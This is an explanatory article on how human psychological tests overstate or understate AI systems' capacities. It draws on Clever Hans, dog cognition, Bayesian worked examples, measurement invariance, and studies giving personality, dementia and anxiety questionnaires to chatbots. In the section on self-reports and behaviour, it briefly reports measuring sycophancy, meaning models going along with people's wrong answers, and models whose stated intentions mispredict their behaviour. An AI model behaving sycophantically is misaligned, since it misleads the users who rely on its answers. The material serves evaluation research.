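# How human psychological tests overstate and understate the cognitive capacities of AI systems

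## What does a psychological test measure, and how can it misjudge an AI system?

Psychologists have developed many tests for humans, from intelligence tests to tasks in which a small child searches for a hidden toy. Researchers now give many of these tests, or close adaptations, to artificial intelligence (AI) systems to find out whether the systems can reason, keep track of objects or work out what another person believes. The results are hard to interpret because a system may pass a test without the ability the test is meant to detect, or fail it despite having that ability.

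Tests designed around humans are often a poor fit for the make-up and experience of a nonhuman subject. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes two errors that can result. Over-attribution is crediting a system with a capacity it lacks, and under-attribution is denying it a capacity it has. The paper takes its remedy from comparative cognition, the study of how nonhuman animals behave and think. Scientists in that field were already arguing over both errors in the early twentieth century.

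Most AI systems that researchers give psychological tests are language models, programs that produce text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words, fragments of words or short runs of digits. The model handles each token as a single symbol. The main stage of training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous quantity of text. After training, a user supplies a text prompt and the model continues it one token at a time. So a psychological test for a language model is usually a written question, and the researcher scores the written reply.

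At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives an observation of its surroundings (often a video game or a simulated room), takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Training makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. Researchers test such an agent by putting it in a situation rather than asking it a question. For example, they might hide something rewarding behind a wall in the simulated room and record where the agent goes. Reinforcement-learning agents and language models overlap as categories, since developers also use rewards to train language models.

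### Constructs, performance and capacity

Psychologists call an ability such as analogical reasoning a construct, meaning a trait or ability that nobody can observe directly and that a test score is supposed to represent. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct rather than something else. The term goes back to *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). A tester can check whether a child solved an analogy correctly, but has to infer that the test measures skill at analogies from many such answers and from how well they predict other things the child does.

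What a test score shows depends on who takes the test. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on her NeurIPS 2025 keynote, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that a test with reasonably good construct validity for humans can still rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems. Medical licensing exams are one of her examples. An exam can cover only a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, and it works because few people could pass without having learned much of the rest. A system that can memorise on a vast scale, or piece together answers from similar questions in its training text, could pass without that wider knowledge, so the same score is weaker evidence of what the system knows than of what a human candidate knows.

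A second distinction is between what a system does on a test and what it can do. Linguists and psychologists call these performance and competence, terms that go back to Noam Chomsky's work in the 1960s. Here, "capacity" means competence. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the terms to the question of when a difference in behaviour between people and machines reflects a deep difference in ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define both terms without presupposing a human mind. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

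The two can come apart in either direction, and Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with students. One cheats and passes an exam without knowing the material. Another knows the material and fails because of nerves. Together with the ordinary cases, this gives four combinations:

| | Capacity present | Capacity absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | The score is a fair guide | Danger of over-attribution (the cheating student) |
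| **Fail** | Danger of under-attribution (the nervous student) | The score is a fair guide |

A researcher who has only the score knows how the subject performed, but not whether it has the capacity the test is meant to measure. Finding that out requires evidence about how the subject arrived at its answers, and the history of animal psychology contains a famous example of how to get it.

### The horse that could not count

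Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who appeared to do arithmetic, read and know the calendar. When his owner, Wilhelm von Osten, asked him a question, Hans tapped out the answer with his hoof. Some of the foremost experts on animal behaviour at first accepted the performance as genuine, according to Beran's *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?* (2012). They had some reason to believe it. Observers suspected a hoax by the trainer, but Mitchell recounts that Hans could answer even when the trainer was away.

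That check ruled out a trick by one man, but whoever was asking the questions could still have been helping the horse. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested for this by giving Hans the same kinds of problem under two conditions, as he describes in *Clever Hans*, his report on the case. In one, the questioner knew the answer; in the other, nobody present did. For reading numerals, Pfungst held up cards so that only the horse could see them. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that no human knew the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the two men repeated each problem knowing the sum, Hans got 29 of 31 right.

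So the answers were coming from the people. To find out how Hans was getting them, Pfungst fitted him with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only 6% of the 35 in which he certainly could not. In another 11 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, because the horse strained so hard to get a view. Hans's high success rate when he could see the questioner also showed that the blinders themselves were not hurting his performance.

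Pfungst then watched von Osten closely and found the signal. When the questioner posed a problem, he involuntarily bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst's report identifies this small head movement as the essential sign, although popular retellings, including Mitchell's, often say that the horse read facial expressions.

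A weaker control would have led to the wrong conclusion. Von Osten had first supplied smaller blinders, set at an angle, and in 39 of 108 trials with them Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner. The horse answered correctly in 72% of those doubtful trials. Anyone who assumed, as von Osten did, that Hans had not seen the questioner in those trials would have concluded that he needed no visual signs. Several observers did report that Hans succeeded with his eyes supposedly covered.

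Beran concludes from the case that a person who knows the answer should not both ask the question and score the response. He also rejects the common excuse that earlier researchers ran the test the same way with children. A flawed procedure is still flawed when researchers use it on a new kind of subject.

### Dogs and the hidden reward

Voudouris and colleagues take their example of under-attribution from research on dogs. Object permanence is the knowledge that an object still exists when it is out of sight. The psychologist Jean Piaget held that it develops in stages over a child's first two years, and the most demanding test in his scheme is invisible displacement. The experimenter puts a toy into a container while the child watches, moves the container behind a screen, takes the toy out where the child can't see, and then shows the child the empty container. A child who has kept track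 of the toy should infer that it is behind the screen.

Dogs do not reliably find a reward hidden in this way. According to Voudouris and colleagues, early researchers concluded that dogs lack object permanence, but later work found that dogs failed because the moving container distracted them and they followed it instead of the reward. Studies using other methods then indicated that dogs do have object permanence.

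In *In what sense are dogs special?*, a review of research on dog cognition, Lea and Osthaus (2018) report that early experiments led to the claim that adult dogs reach Piaget's highest stage of object permanence. Later work cast doubt on this. Dogs generally did worse when they could not see the object being moved, and their behaviour did not match that of children or great apes. Most recent experimenters attributed the dogs' successes to learned associations rather than to any mental representation of the hidden object. If that explanation is right, the early experiments overstated the dogs' understanding.

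There is limited evidence that the container itself lowers dogs' performance. Lea and Osthaus cite an experiment in which dogs did worse with such a device even when the displacement was *visible*, so that they had no hidden movement to work out. They say it is possible that the device also explains the failures on the harder task. Other methods don't use the device. In one, an experimenter put food into a box at one end of a beam and then rotated the beam. Dogs searched the correct box, some of them even after a delay. *Now You See It, Now You Don't* (Zentall and Pattison, 2016) reports that dogs looked longer at an object that seemed to have changed colour or size behind a screen than at one that had not. In *People permanence*, a study of 75 pet dogs, a person hid behind one of two screens and then moved, unseen, behind the other. Dogs found their owner after the switch, though only some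 of them found a stranger, and controls ruled out smell and hearing as explanations.

Researchers still disagree about whether dogs can, in general, track objects that are moved while hidden. The experiments support a narrower point that also applies to other subjects. If an apparatus lowers an animal's performance even on an easier task that the animal can otherwise do, failing the harder task with that apparatus is poor evidence that the animal lacks the capacity.

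Voudouris and colleagues pair each animal example with one from AI. Image-recognition networks can sort photographs of common objects more accurately than people do, yet their accuracy can drop sharply after changes to the images that a person would not notice, because they mostly rely on surface features such as texture. Tests can also understate a system's ability. Language models have made mistakes on sums with large numbers, but Voudouris and colleagues cite work from 2024 that greatly improved the results by splitting the digits into tokens from right to left. This suggests that much of the difficulty came from how the digits were split rather than from the arithmetic.

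### How much a pass or a fail should count

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, lets us estimate roughly how large the two errors are. The figures below are illustrations, not experimental results, and they simplify by assuming that a system either has a capacity or lacks it.

Suppose a researcher begins by thinking it 50% likely that a system has some capacity. On a sound test, 90% of subjects with the capacity pass and 10% of those without it pass. Bayes' rule gives the probability of the capacity after a pass:

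(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.90

Now suppose that the test items have leaked into the training text, so that 80% of systems without the capacity also pass. The 0.1 in the formula becomes 0.8, and the result drops to about 53%, so the researcher has learned almost nothing from the pass.

A test can also understate a system's capacity. Suppose the items have not leaked, but the test makes extra demands, such as an awkward answer format, so that only 30% of systems with the capacity pass, and still 10% of those without it. Then 70% of capable systems fail, as do 90% of incapable ones. A fail lowers the probability that a system has the capacity only from 50% to about 44%, whereas a fail on the sound test would have lowered it to 10%.

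| Test | Pass rate with capacity | Pass rate without | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Leaked items | 90% | 80% | 53% | 33% |
| Extra demands | 30% | 10% | 75% | 44% |

Leaked test items make a pass uninformative, but a fail is still moderately informative because a system that fails despite that help probably lacks the capacity. Extra demands have the opposite effect, making a fail uninformative while a pass still suggests that the system has the capacity. A score from a flawed test can therefore be useful if the researcher knows which flaw the test has.

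Pfungst's figures fit the same scheme. Hans could not add, but he gave the right sum 29 times out of 31 when his questioners knew it and 3 times out of 31 when nobody did. Even if a horse that could add never made a mistake, one correct answer when the questioner knew the sum would raise the probability that the horse could add from 50% to only about 52%. When nobody knew the sum, one correct answer would raise it from 50% to about 91%. The problems were equally hard in both conditions. Keeping the sum from the questioners changed only how often a horse that could not add would get them right.

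More questions of the same kind may not help. If a model has memorised an entire leaked test, a hundred correct answers are hardly better evidence than one, because they all have the same cause. The pass rates are also a weak point in practice. Psychologists can estimate them for humans by testing many people, but applying them to an AI system assumes something like measurement invariance, meaning that subjects with the same level of a trait have the same distribution of answers whatever group they belong to.

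### Two biases that feed each other

Where nobody has measured the rates, researchers rely on assumptions, which can overstate or understate a system's capacities. Anthropomorphic bias is the tendency to ascribe human qualities to a system without enough evidence. Mitchell gives the example of photographs of a smiling baby, a smiling monkey and a smiling robot. The monkey is terrified and a program produces the robot's smile, yet all three look happy at first glance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) traces the tendency to superficial resemblances such as natural language and an emotional tone, to machines doing tasks that people usually do, to the setting in which people meet a system and to the words they use to describe it. Language models that take psychological tests meet most of these conditions. In the worked example, the bias would mean assuming that hardly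 any system could pass without the capacity, because hardly any human could.

Anthropocentric bias is holding a system to human standards without justifying that those standards apply. One form is assuming that a system with a given capacity would pass a test of it because a human with that capacity would. Another is overestimating the human performance used for comparison. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner observes that critics have examined machine scores with great scepticism but have seldom examined human performance, so nonhuman systems are compared with an inflated picture of what people can do. Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation".

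Millière and Rathkopf think the two biases are connected. They argue that psychologists who study humans use the distinction between performance and competence to explain away both successes and failures, whereas people who study language models use it almost only to discount successes. They suspect the motive is a respectable wish to restrain anthropomorphism. But a researcher who searches every pass for a shortcut and takes every fail at face value will drift towards denying capacities, whether or not the system has them. Researchers can just as easily drift the other way. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz warn in an earlier version of their article, *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), that correcting for under-attribution risks over-attribution.

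With the illustrative figures, correcting for only one of two flaws can lead to a larger error than correcting for neither. Suppose a system passes the test with leaked items and fails the test with extra demands, and suppose the two results are independent once one knows whether the system has the capacity. A researcher who starts at 50% and allows for both flaws ends up at about 47%. One who allows for neither ends up at exactly 50%, because the two mistakes cancel. But one who allows only for the leak ends up at 11%, and one who allows only for the extra demands ends up at 88%.

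Passes still need to be examined, but an explanation for a fail needs the same kind of support as an explanation for a pass, because a determined researcher can think up a possible leak or distraction for almost any result. Pfungst tested his idea that the questioner might be helping the horse by removing the help and counting the correct answers that remained.

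## Can a test calibrated on humans be scored on an AI system?

The worked example used invented pass rates, but in a real psychological test the figures used to interpret a score come from people. Psychologists choose the questions, set the scoring and place the cut-offs by studying how a particular human group answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers who interpret a language model's score as they would a person's commit an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing they are measuring. They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean that it had died.

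### How psychologists build a test

Sühr and colleagues use a personality questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory-2, as their example. Its designers began with a construct model, a theory of what there is to measure. Their theory was that much of the variation in how people behave reflects five traits: open-mindedness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. To measure the traits, the designers wrote items, short statements that a person rates from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly". They wrote the items for a target population, English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.

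Designers then give the items to a sample of that population and run a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which answers rise and fall together from person to person. If the theory is right, answers to the extraversion items should correlate with each other and have little correlation with answers to the conscientiousness items. Designers rewrite or drop items that fail this check and collect new answers. They usually hold some data back to check that the final selection also works on answers they did not use to choose it. Only then can they score an individual and use the score to predict what that person will do.

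A language model enters this process only when someone gives it the finished questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues distinguish two problems that can then occur. One is population mismatch, which means that the model does not belong to the group whose answers were used to set the scoring, so the links between items and traits may not hold for it. Researchers could in principle fix this by collecting answers from models and estimating the links again.

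Construct mismatch is a problem with the theory behind a test. The five traits summarise the behaviour of beings with bodies and social lives, and summarising a language model's behaviour may require quite different traits. New estimates would not help if a trait has no counterpart in the model. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) gives the example of a model that endorses "I worry about the future". Human anxiety presupposes an experience of time, a lasting self and a body that threats can harm, and nobody has established that current language models have these.

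### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a precise way to state what must hold before a test can move from one group to another. It starts from a simple model of how a person answers item number i:

X_i = α_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

Here X_i is the answer and ξ is the person's true level of the trait. The intercept α_i is the average answer from people at the zero point of the trait scale. The loading λ_i is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit, so it measures how informative the item is about the trait. The noise term ε_i covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a misread word.

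Sühr and colleagues take their definition of measurement invariance from the psychometrician William Meredith, who published it in 1993. A test X is invariant with respect to a group g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every trait level y and every possible set of answers, where F is the distribution of the answers. In words, the group makes no difference to the answers once the trait level is fixed.

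Suppose, for example, that an item has an intercept of 3 and a loading of 0.6 for humans, with the trait measured in standard deviations from the human average. Suppose training has also made a model inclined to agree with flattering statements about itself, so that its intercept is 4. If the model has the same level of the trait as the average person, it will answer 4 on average. A tester who applies the human values will place it (4 − 3) / 0.6, or about 1.7, standard deviations above the average person.

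Researchers usually check for invariance by estimating the intercepts and loadings separately in each group and testing whether they differ. Under metric invariance, a weaker form, the loadings match but the intercepts may not. It can then still make sense to say that one model scores higher than another, but not that a model scores higher than people.

### A personality inventory given to GPT-4

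Sühr and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on the statement "Is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which belongs to the open-mindedness scale. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness and no more than 0.22 on any other trait. They then gave the whole inventory 100 times to a June 2023 version of GPT-4. The item's loading on open-mindedness was 0.25, and its loadings on all traits were below 0.3, the usual threshold for saying that an item measures a trait. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for. For open-mindedness, this was about 36% in people and 6% in GPT-4.

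However, the human loadings come from differences between 470 people, while the GPT-4 loadings come from differences between 100 runs of one model, which varied because the software picks each token partly at random. If GPT-4 had a fixed level of open-mindedness, it would be the same in every run, so the answers to even a good item could not vary with it. A psychologist who gave the inventory to one person 100 times would have the same problem. GPT-4 gave the same answer in every run to 18 of the 60 items, and the researchers had to leave those items out.

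The result is evidence against treating runs of GPT-4 as if they were different people, which several research groups had done. It is much weaker evidence about whether the inventory could detect differences between models. Sühr and colleagues say they avoided treating each model as an individual because that would require a representative sample of models, which nobody has defined. They add that other ways of producing variation, such as telling the model to answer as a particular character, did not yield invariance either.

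Average scores can look human even when they don't reflect any trait. Many inventories contain reverse-keyed items, which a person high on the trait should reject, such as "I am quiet" on an extraversion scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, the scorer converts an answer to a reverse-keyed item by subtracting it from 6. If a model answers 4 to everything on a test in which half the items are reverse-keyed, the ordinary items score 4, the reverse-keyed ones score 2, and the average is 3.0. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66, so the model would look like an ordinary person on every trait.

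Any other constant answer would also have given 3.0, because the two halves always cancel. This helps with human respondents. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, and reverse-keying removes that tendency from the score so that it better reflects the trait. In the example, the answers reflect only that tendency, and reverse-keying hides it. Sühr and colleagues report this pattern in models trained to follow instructions, and Lin cites models that agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. A researcher can detect the problem by comparing the two halves before combining them, since someone who really is outgoing agrees with one half and disagrees with the other.

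Sühr and colleagues draw on the psychologist Paul Meehl, who wanted theories to face tests they could easily fail. Comparing a model's average scores with the human average is a poor test of whether the model has a personality. Random answers would often produce scores close to the human average, and if the scores were far from it, a researcher could say that the model had an unusual personality.

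### A dementia screen given to chatbots

Clinical tests add a cut-off, a score at which a doctor starts to suspect illness. In *Age against the machine*, Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave five chatbots the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a set of short tasks that doctors use to look for early signs of dementia. Doctors generally regard a score of 26 or more out of 30 as normal. The researchers gave the chatbots the same instructions as patients, but in writing. A chatbot could print an asterisk where a patient would tap on hearing the letter A, and it could draw with typed characters. The article appeared in the Christmas issue of *The BMJ*, and much of it is tongue-in-cheek.

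| Section (points available) | ChatGPT 4 | ChatGPT 4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing and planning (5) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Naming animals (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Attention (6) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Language (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Abstraction (2) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Delayed recall (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Time and place (6) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
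| **Total (30)** | **25** | **26** | **25** | **16** | **22** |

Every chatbot except ChatGPT 4o showed at least mild cognitive impairment by the human standard. The headline of BMJ Group's press release was *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*.

ChatGPT 4 and Claude each lost two points because they did not say where they were. Otherwise, both would have scored 27 and passed. Claude replied that the place and city would depend on where the user was. A patient who can't name the city is probably disoriented, but Claude's answer is reasonable for a program running in an unspecified data centre and talking to a stranger. Claude also got no credit on the trail-making task, in which the patient draws a line through numbers and letters in order, although it described the correct route in words.

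Other lost points probably do reflect a weakness. None of the five chatbots drew a clock with its hands in the right place, and only ChatGPT 4o managed the harder part of a separate test in which the names of colours appear in ink of another colour. *Humans Outperform Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) in Non-Verbal Tests*, written after the release of ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 3, still found that people did better at mentally rotating objects and reasoning about figures. The clock test shows that these models were bad at drawing clocks, but calling this an "impairment" relies on the human population the test was calibrated on.

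A total of 25 suggests that a patient has declined from an earlier, better state, and the cut-off is useful because people with and without a diagnosis tend to fall on different sides of it. A chatbot has no such earlier state. Dayan and colleagues note that "older" versions scored lower, as older patients do, and joke that the six-point gap between the two Geminis may indicate rapidly progressing dementia. The gap arose because Google released a different system that scored higher, not because Gemini 1 got worse.

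The researchers say they meant the clinical terms only as a metaphor, but they seem serious when they conclude that the results challenge the idea that AI will soon replace doctors. That conclusion needs evidence that a chatbot's score on this test predicts how well it diagnoses patients, and they offer none. *DiAbot*, a later paper on a chatbot for dementia screening, also treats the results as more than a metaphor, citing the scores below the cut-off among results that "map a clear design boundary" for such systems.

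The same cut-off can work for one group of people and fail for another. *Assessing the Utility of Automated and Pen‐And‐Paper Cognitive Assessment Tools* reports on cognitively healthy adults from ethnic minorities in the UK. Only 52.5% scored in the normal range on the Montreal test, compared with 96.5% on another dementia screen. Pass rates across the assessments were lower among people with less schooling or weaker English. If the cut-off misclassifies nearly half of a healthy human group, there is little reason to trust it for a chatbot without checking.

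### Chatbots as therapy clients

The dementia screen risked understating what chatbots could do, whereas a study of chatbots in psychotherapy risked crediting them with an inner life. In *When AI Takes the Couch*, Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues (2025) told ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini that they were clients and the researcher was their therapist. They asked the chatbots open questions about early years, relationships and fears, taken from a list for human therapists, and then gave them more than twenty standard questionnaires. They published an expanded version with controlled experiments in July 2026.

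The chatbots produced life stories, and Gemini described its training as a childhood with strict parents and its safety testing as betrayal. Some test scores were extreme by human standards. The GAD-7 has seven questions about anxiety and a maximum score of 21. For humans, scores of 5, 10 and 15 mark the start of the mild, moderate and severe ranges. Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 15 when given the questions one at a time and 19 when given them all at once. A version of ChatGPT from the GPT-5 family scored 12 when given them one at a time and 0 when given them all at once. Claude declined to play the client and said it had no feelings to report.

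One of the later experiments bears directly on what such scores mean. Khadangi and colleagues kept the GAD-7 the same and varied only the manner of the interviewer, with 25 sessions for each style:

| Interviewer's style | Mean GAD-7 score | Sessions in the human moderate or severe range |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, restating each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
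| Neutral, structured | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

The last row covers 24 sessions because it leaves out one in which the chatbot refused to give numbers. The chatbots correctly named the questionnaire in all 100 sessions, so recognising the test cannot by itself explain the zeros.

A human patient may also admit to more anxiety when the therapist is kind. But a patient's score is supposed to reflect how they have been over the past two weeks, which the interviewer's manner cannot change. The chatbot's score depended almost entirely on that manner. The GAD-7 cut-offs were also set by comparing scores with clinicians' independent diagnoses, and there are no independently diagnosed anxious chatbots to allow the same comparison. If we reject the score of 13 after a warm conversation as evidence of anxiety, we should also reject the 0 after a neutral one as evidence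 of calm.

Khadangi and colleagues argue that the stories are more than a role prompted by the therapy setting, though they don't claim that the chatbots suffer. They point out that the same themes came up in the first answer of a fresh conversation and in a mock performance review. However, their count of themes includes plain references to training and limits. When they told the chatbots to refer to themselves only as "the model" and to avoid emotional language, shame no longer appeared in any of the 175 answers, while limits still came up in 99% of them and training in 60%. A language model that has to talk about its own past has little else to mention, so these references may be ordinary description. The distress, which is what the GAD-7 measures, varied with the instructions and the interviewer.

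### When self-reports predict behaviour

The evidence on whether a model's answers about itself are worthless is more mixed than these cases might suggest. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2026, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues tested whether what 11 models reported about themselves matched what they then did. The researchers suspected that earlier studies had failed to find a match partly because those studies used broad personality traits, which predict particular actions poorly in humans too. In humans, the correlation between such traits and particular actions rarely exceeds 0.20, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

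So alongside the Big Five they used questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, which concern attitudes and intentions towards one specific action. A model rates how carefully it intends to turn over cards in this card game, rather than how cautious it is in general. In people, stated intentions of this kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

The four behavioural tasks measured risk-taking, through a card game; sycophancy, here meaning a readiness to go along with other people's wrong answers; honesty, here meaning whether the model's confidence suited its answers; and implicit bias, through word associations. The researchers ran each model about 54 times per task, varying its settings and instructions, and checked whether the runs with higher self-reports also showed more of the behaviour. The questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation in half of the comparisons,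 while in the rest the task came in a new conversation with no record of the questionnaire.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour in one setting and in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

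Within one conversation, the average correlation for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking was 0.40, close to the human figure. The Big Five traits did not predict behavior on the tasks. Of 88 correlations between a trait and a task, 3 were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 4.

When the questionnaire and the behavioural test took place in separate conversations, the agreement between them vanished for sycophancy. The models' statements about themselves stayed fairly similar from one setting to the other (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour did not. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that the questionnaire had been influencing the behaviour when both were in the same conversation. A user who relied on the questionnaire to predict how the model would behave in a later conversation would be misled. For honesty, most of the agreement remained.

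On implicit bias, the relation was stable but reversed, with runs that stated a stronger intention to be unbiased giving *more* stereotyped answers. The researchers count this as consistent with theory because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same reversal. That standard is generous, since human studies more often find a weak positive relation. A reliable negative correlation is as useful for prediction as a positive one, but only after someone has measured it. Without that measurement, anyone who took the models' stated intentions at face value would have predicted the opposite of the result.

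The models also differed greatly. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation across separate conversations, while Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correlation was strongly negative even within one conversation. Giving the models characters to play made their self-reports steadier in most cases but did not restore the correlation with behaviour in any model that had lost it. So validating a questionnaire on one model, or on one kind of behaviour, is weak evidence that it will be valid for another.

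### An error about kinds, or a missing check?

Sühr and colleagues object to transferring a human test to language models without validating it again. Despite using the word "ontological", they do not claim that a language model is the wrong kind of thing to have a personality. If it were, no data could make its score valid. They grant that nobody can prove that language models lack personality. Lin likewise describes the assumptions behind such transfers as "empirically testable". On this reading, the error is failing to revalidate the test, and a test that passes validation may be used.

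Some tests pass a similar check. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 a 13-item questionnaire about how useful Amazon's product recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to keep buying. The items grouped into the three intended scales, the scales stayed distinct, and the relations between them resembled those in people. Only LLaMA-2 fell short on one criterion, and the stronger models did better than their predecessors.

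But none of these models shops on Amazon. A model can answer items such as "I will definitely purchase products again from Amazon" in a pattern that passes statistical checks without intending to buy anything. The models' answers also barely changed from run to run, so Li and colleagues started each run with a random question and a random answer, then had the model continue from there. The differences between runs therefore began with a random draw, whereas in a human sample they would come from people's different opinions.

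Li and colleagues interpret the result as evidence of psychological reasoning, by which they mean how well the models can reproduce the relationships among people's attitudes. That interpretation is reasonable, but it changes the construct the questionnaire measures from the respondent's own attitudes to the respondent's knowledge of other people's attitudes.

Measurement invariance is necessary for comparing people with models, but matching statistics cannot show what the scores measure. Sühr and colleagues, like Lin, rely on a stricter definition of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom and colleagues, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists in the subject and differences in it cause the differences in scores. Kocielnik and colleagues' honesty result is promising by that standard, because something that lasts across conversations seems to affect both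 the self-report and the behaviour, though it need not be what makes a person honest.

The objection also has less force against tests of ability than against tests of personality or mood. Anxiety is partly a feeling, whereas competence, as Millière and Rathkopf define it, does not presuppose a human mind. A chatbot that repeats a string of digits backwards has done the task, even if the task was designed for humans. But the human norms do not apply to it. We can report that it scored six out of six on attention, but calling that score "normal for an adult" treats the chatbot as a member of a population to which it does not belong.

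Checking each test separately is also difficult, because researchers have to decide which models to sample. One public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, many built from the same few originals, and new releases keep changing the population. Invariance can also fail between models. MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so extra training on legal texts can raise a model's average score without making it more intelligent in general. Sühr and colleagues want researchers to develop tests specifically for AI, but those tests would also need a target population.

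## How can an AI system pass a test without the capacity?

Even a test designed for AI systems can give a high score to a system without the capacity, if the system has some other way of getting the answers right. Language models have more of these ways than people do, partly because they train on far more text than anyone could read. Four of them matter most for psychological tests:

| Source of the right answer | How it works | Control that can expose it |
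|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data included the test items | Use items written after training ended |
| Retrieval from similar items | The model applies the solution of a familiar item that looks alike | Keep the wording but change the solution |
| Shortcut | Some feature of the items happens to go with the right answer | Remove that feature, or remove the information the task requires |
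| Common text | The right answer is also a likely piece of text | Set the same task with unlikely answers |

### Contamination

If a test and its answers are on the web, a model may learn to reproduce them during training. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had scored highly on the bar exam and other tests for humans, and that it had searched the training data for the questions. *How do we know how smart AI systems are?* (Mitchell, 2023) points out that this search looked for exact matches and would miss a question in slightly different words. Critics instead compared GPT-4's results on one set of coding problems by publication date. It did much better on problems published before its training data ended than on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems.

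Researchers can also ask a model to recite test items. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the first 40% of each of 30 well-known riddles and asked them to continue word for word. The models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly, and those that recited more riddles also solved more (a rank correlation of 0.88).

A model may have seen a test question before without relying on memory to answer it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded 100 questions from MMLU, an exam for language models with many questions available online. GPT-4o got 59% right in the original wording, 68% when the questions were paraphrased and 59% when they referred to their subject indirectly. If it had been relying on memorised wording, its score should have fallen when the wording changed.

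### The bat-and-ball problem

A model can also benefit from having seen questions *like* the one in the test. The best-studied example is the Cognitive Reflection Test, which the psychologist Shane Frederick published in 2005. In its most famous item, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20. In humans, the test measures how readily people check an answer that comes easily to mind.

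Hagendorff and Fabi (2023) used new items in *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* because the originals are widely available online. Research assistants who did not know the hypothesis wrote 50 variants of each of the test's three problems. In one variant of the first, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more. In the second kind of problem, 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, and the question is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets (still 5 minutes). In the third, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the question is when it covers half the lake (day 47, though many people say day 24).

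The earliest models, such as GPT-1, mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor the tempting wrong answer people usually give. A late version of GPT-3 gave that wrong answer to 86.7% of the 150 problems and the right one to 5.3%. GPT-4 got 98.6% right. On a larger set that added 50 trick questions about facts, GPT-3 got 10.5% right, ChatGPT 79.5%, and GPT-4 97%.

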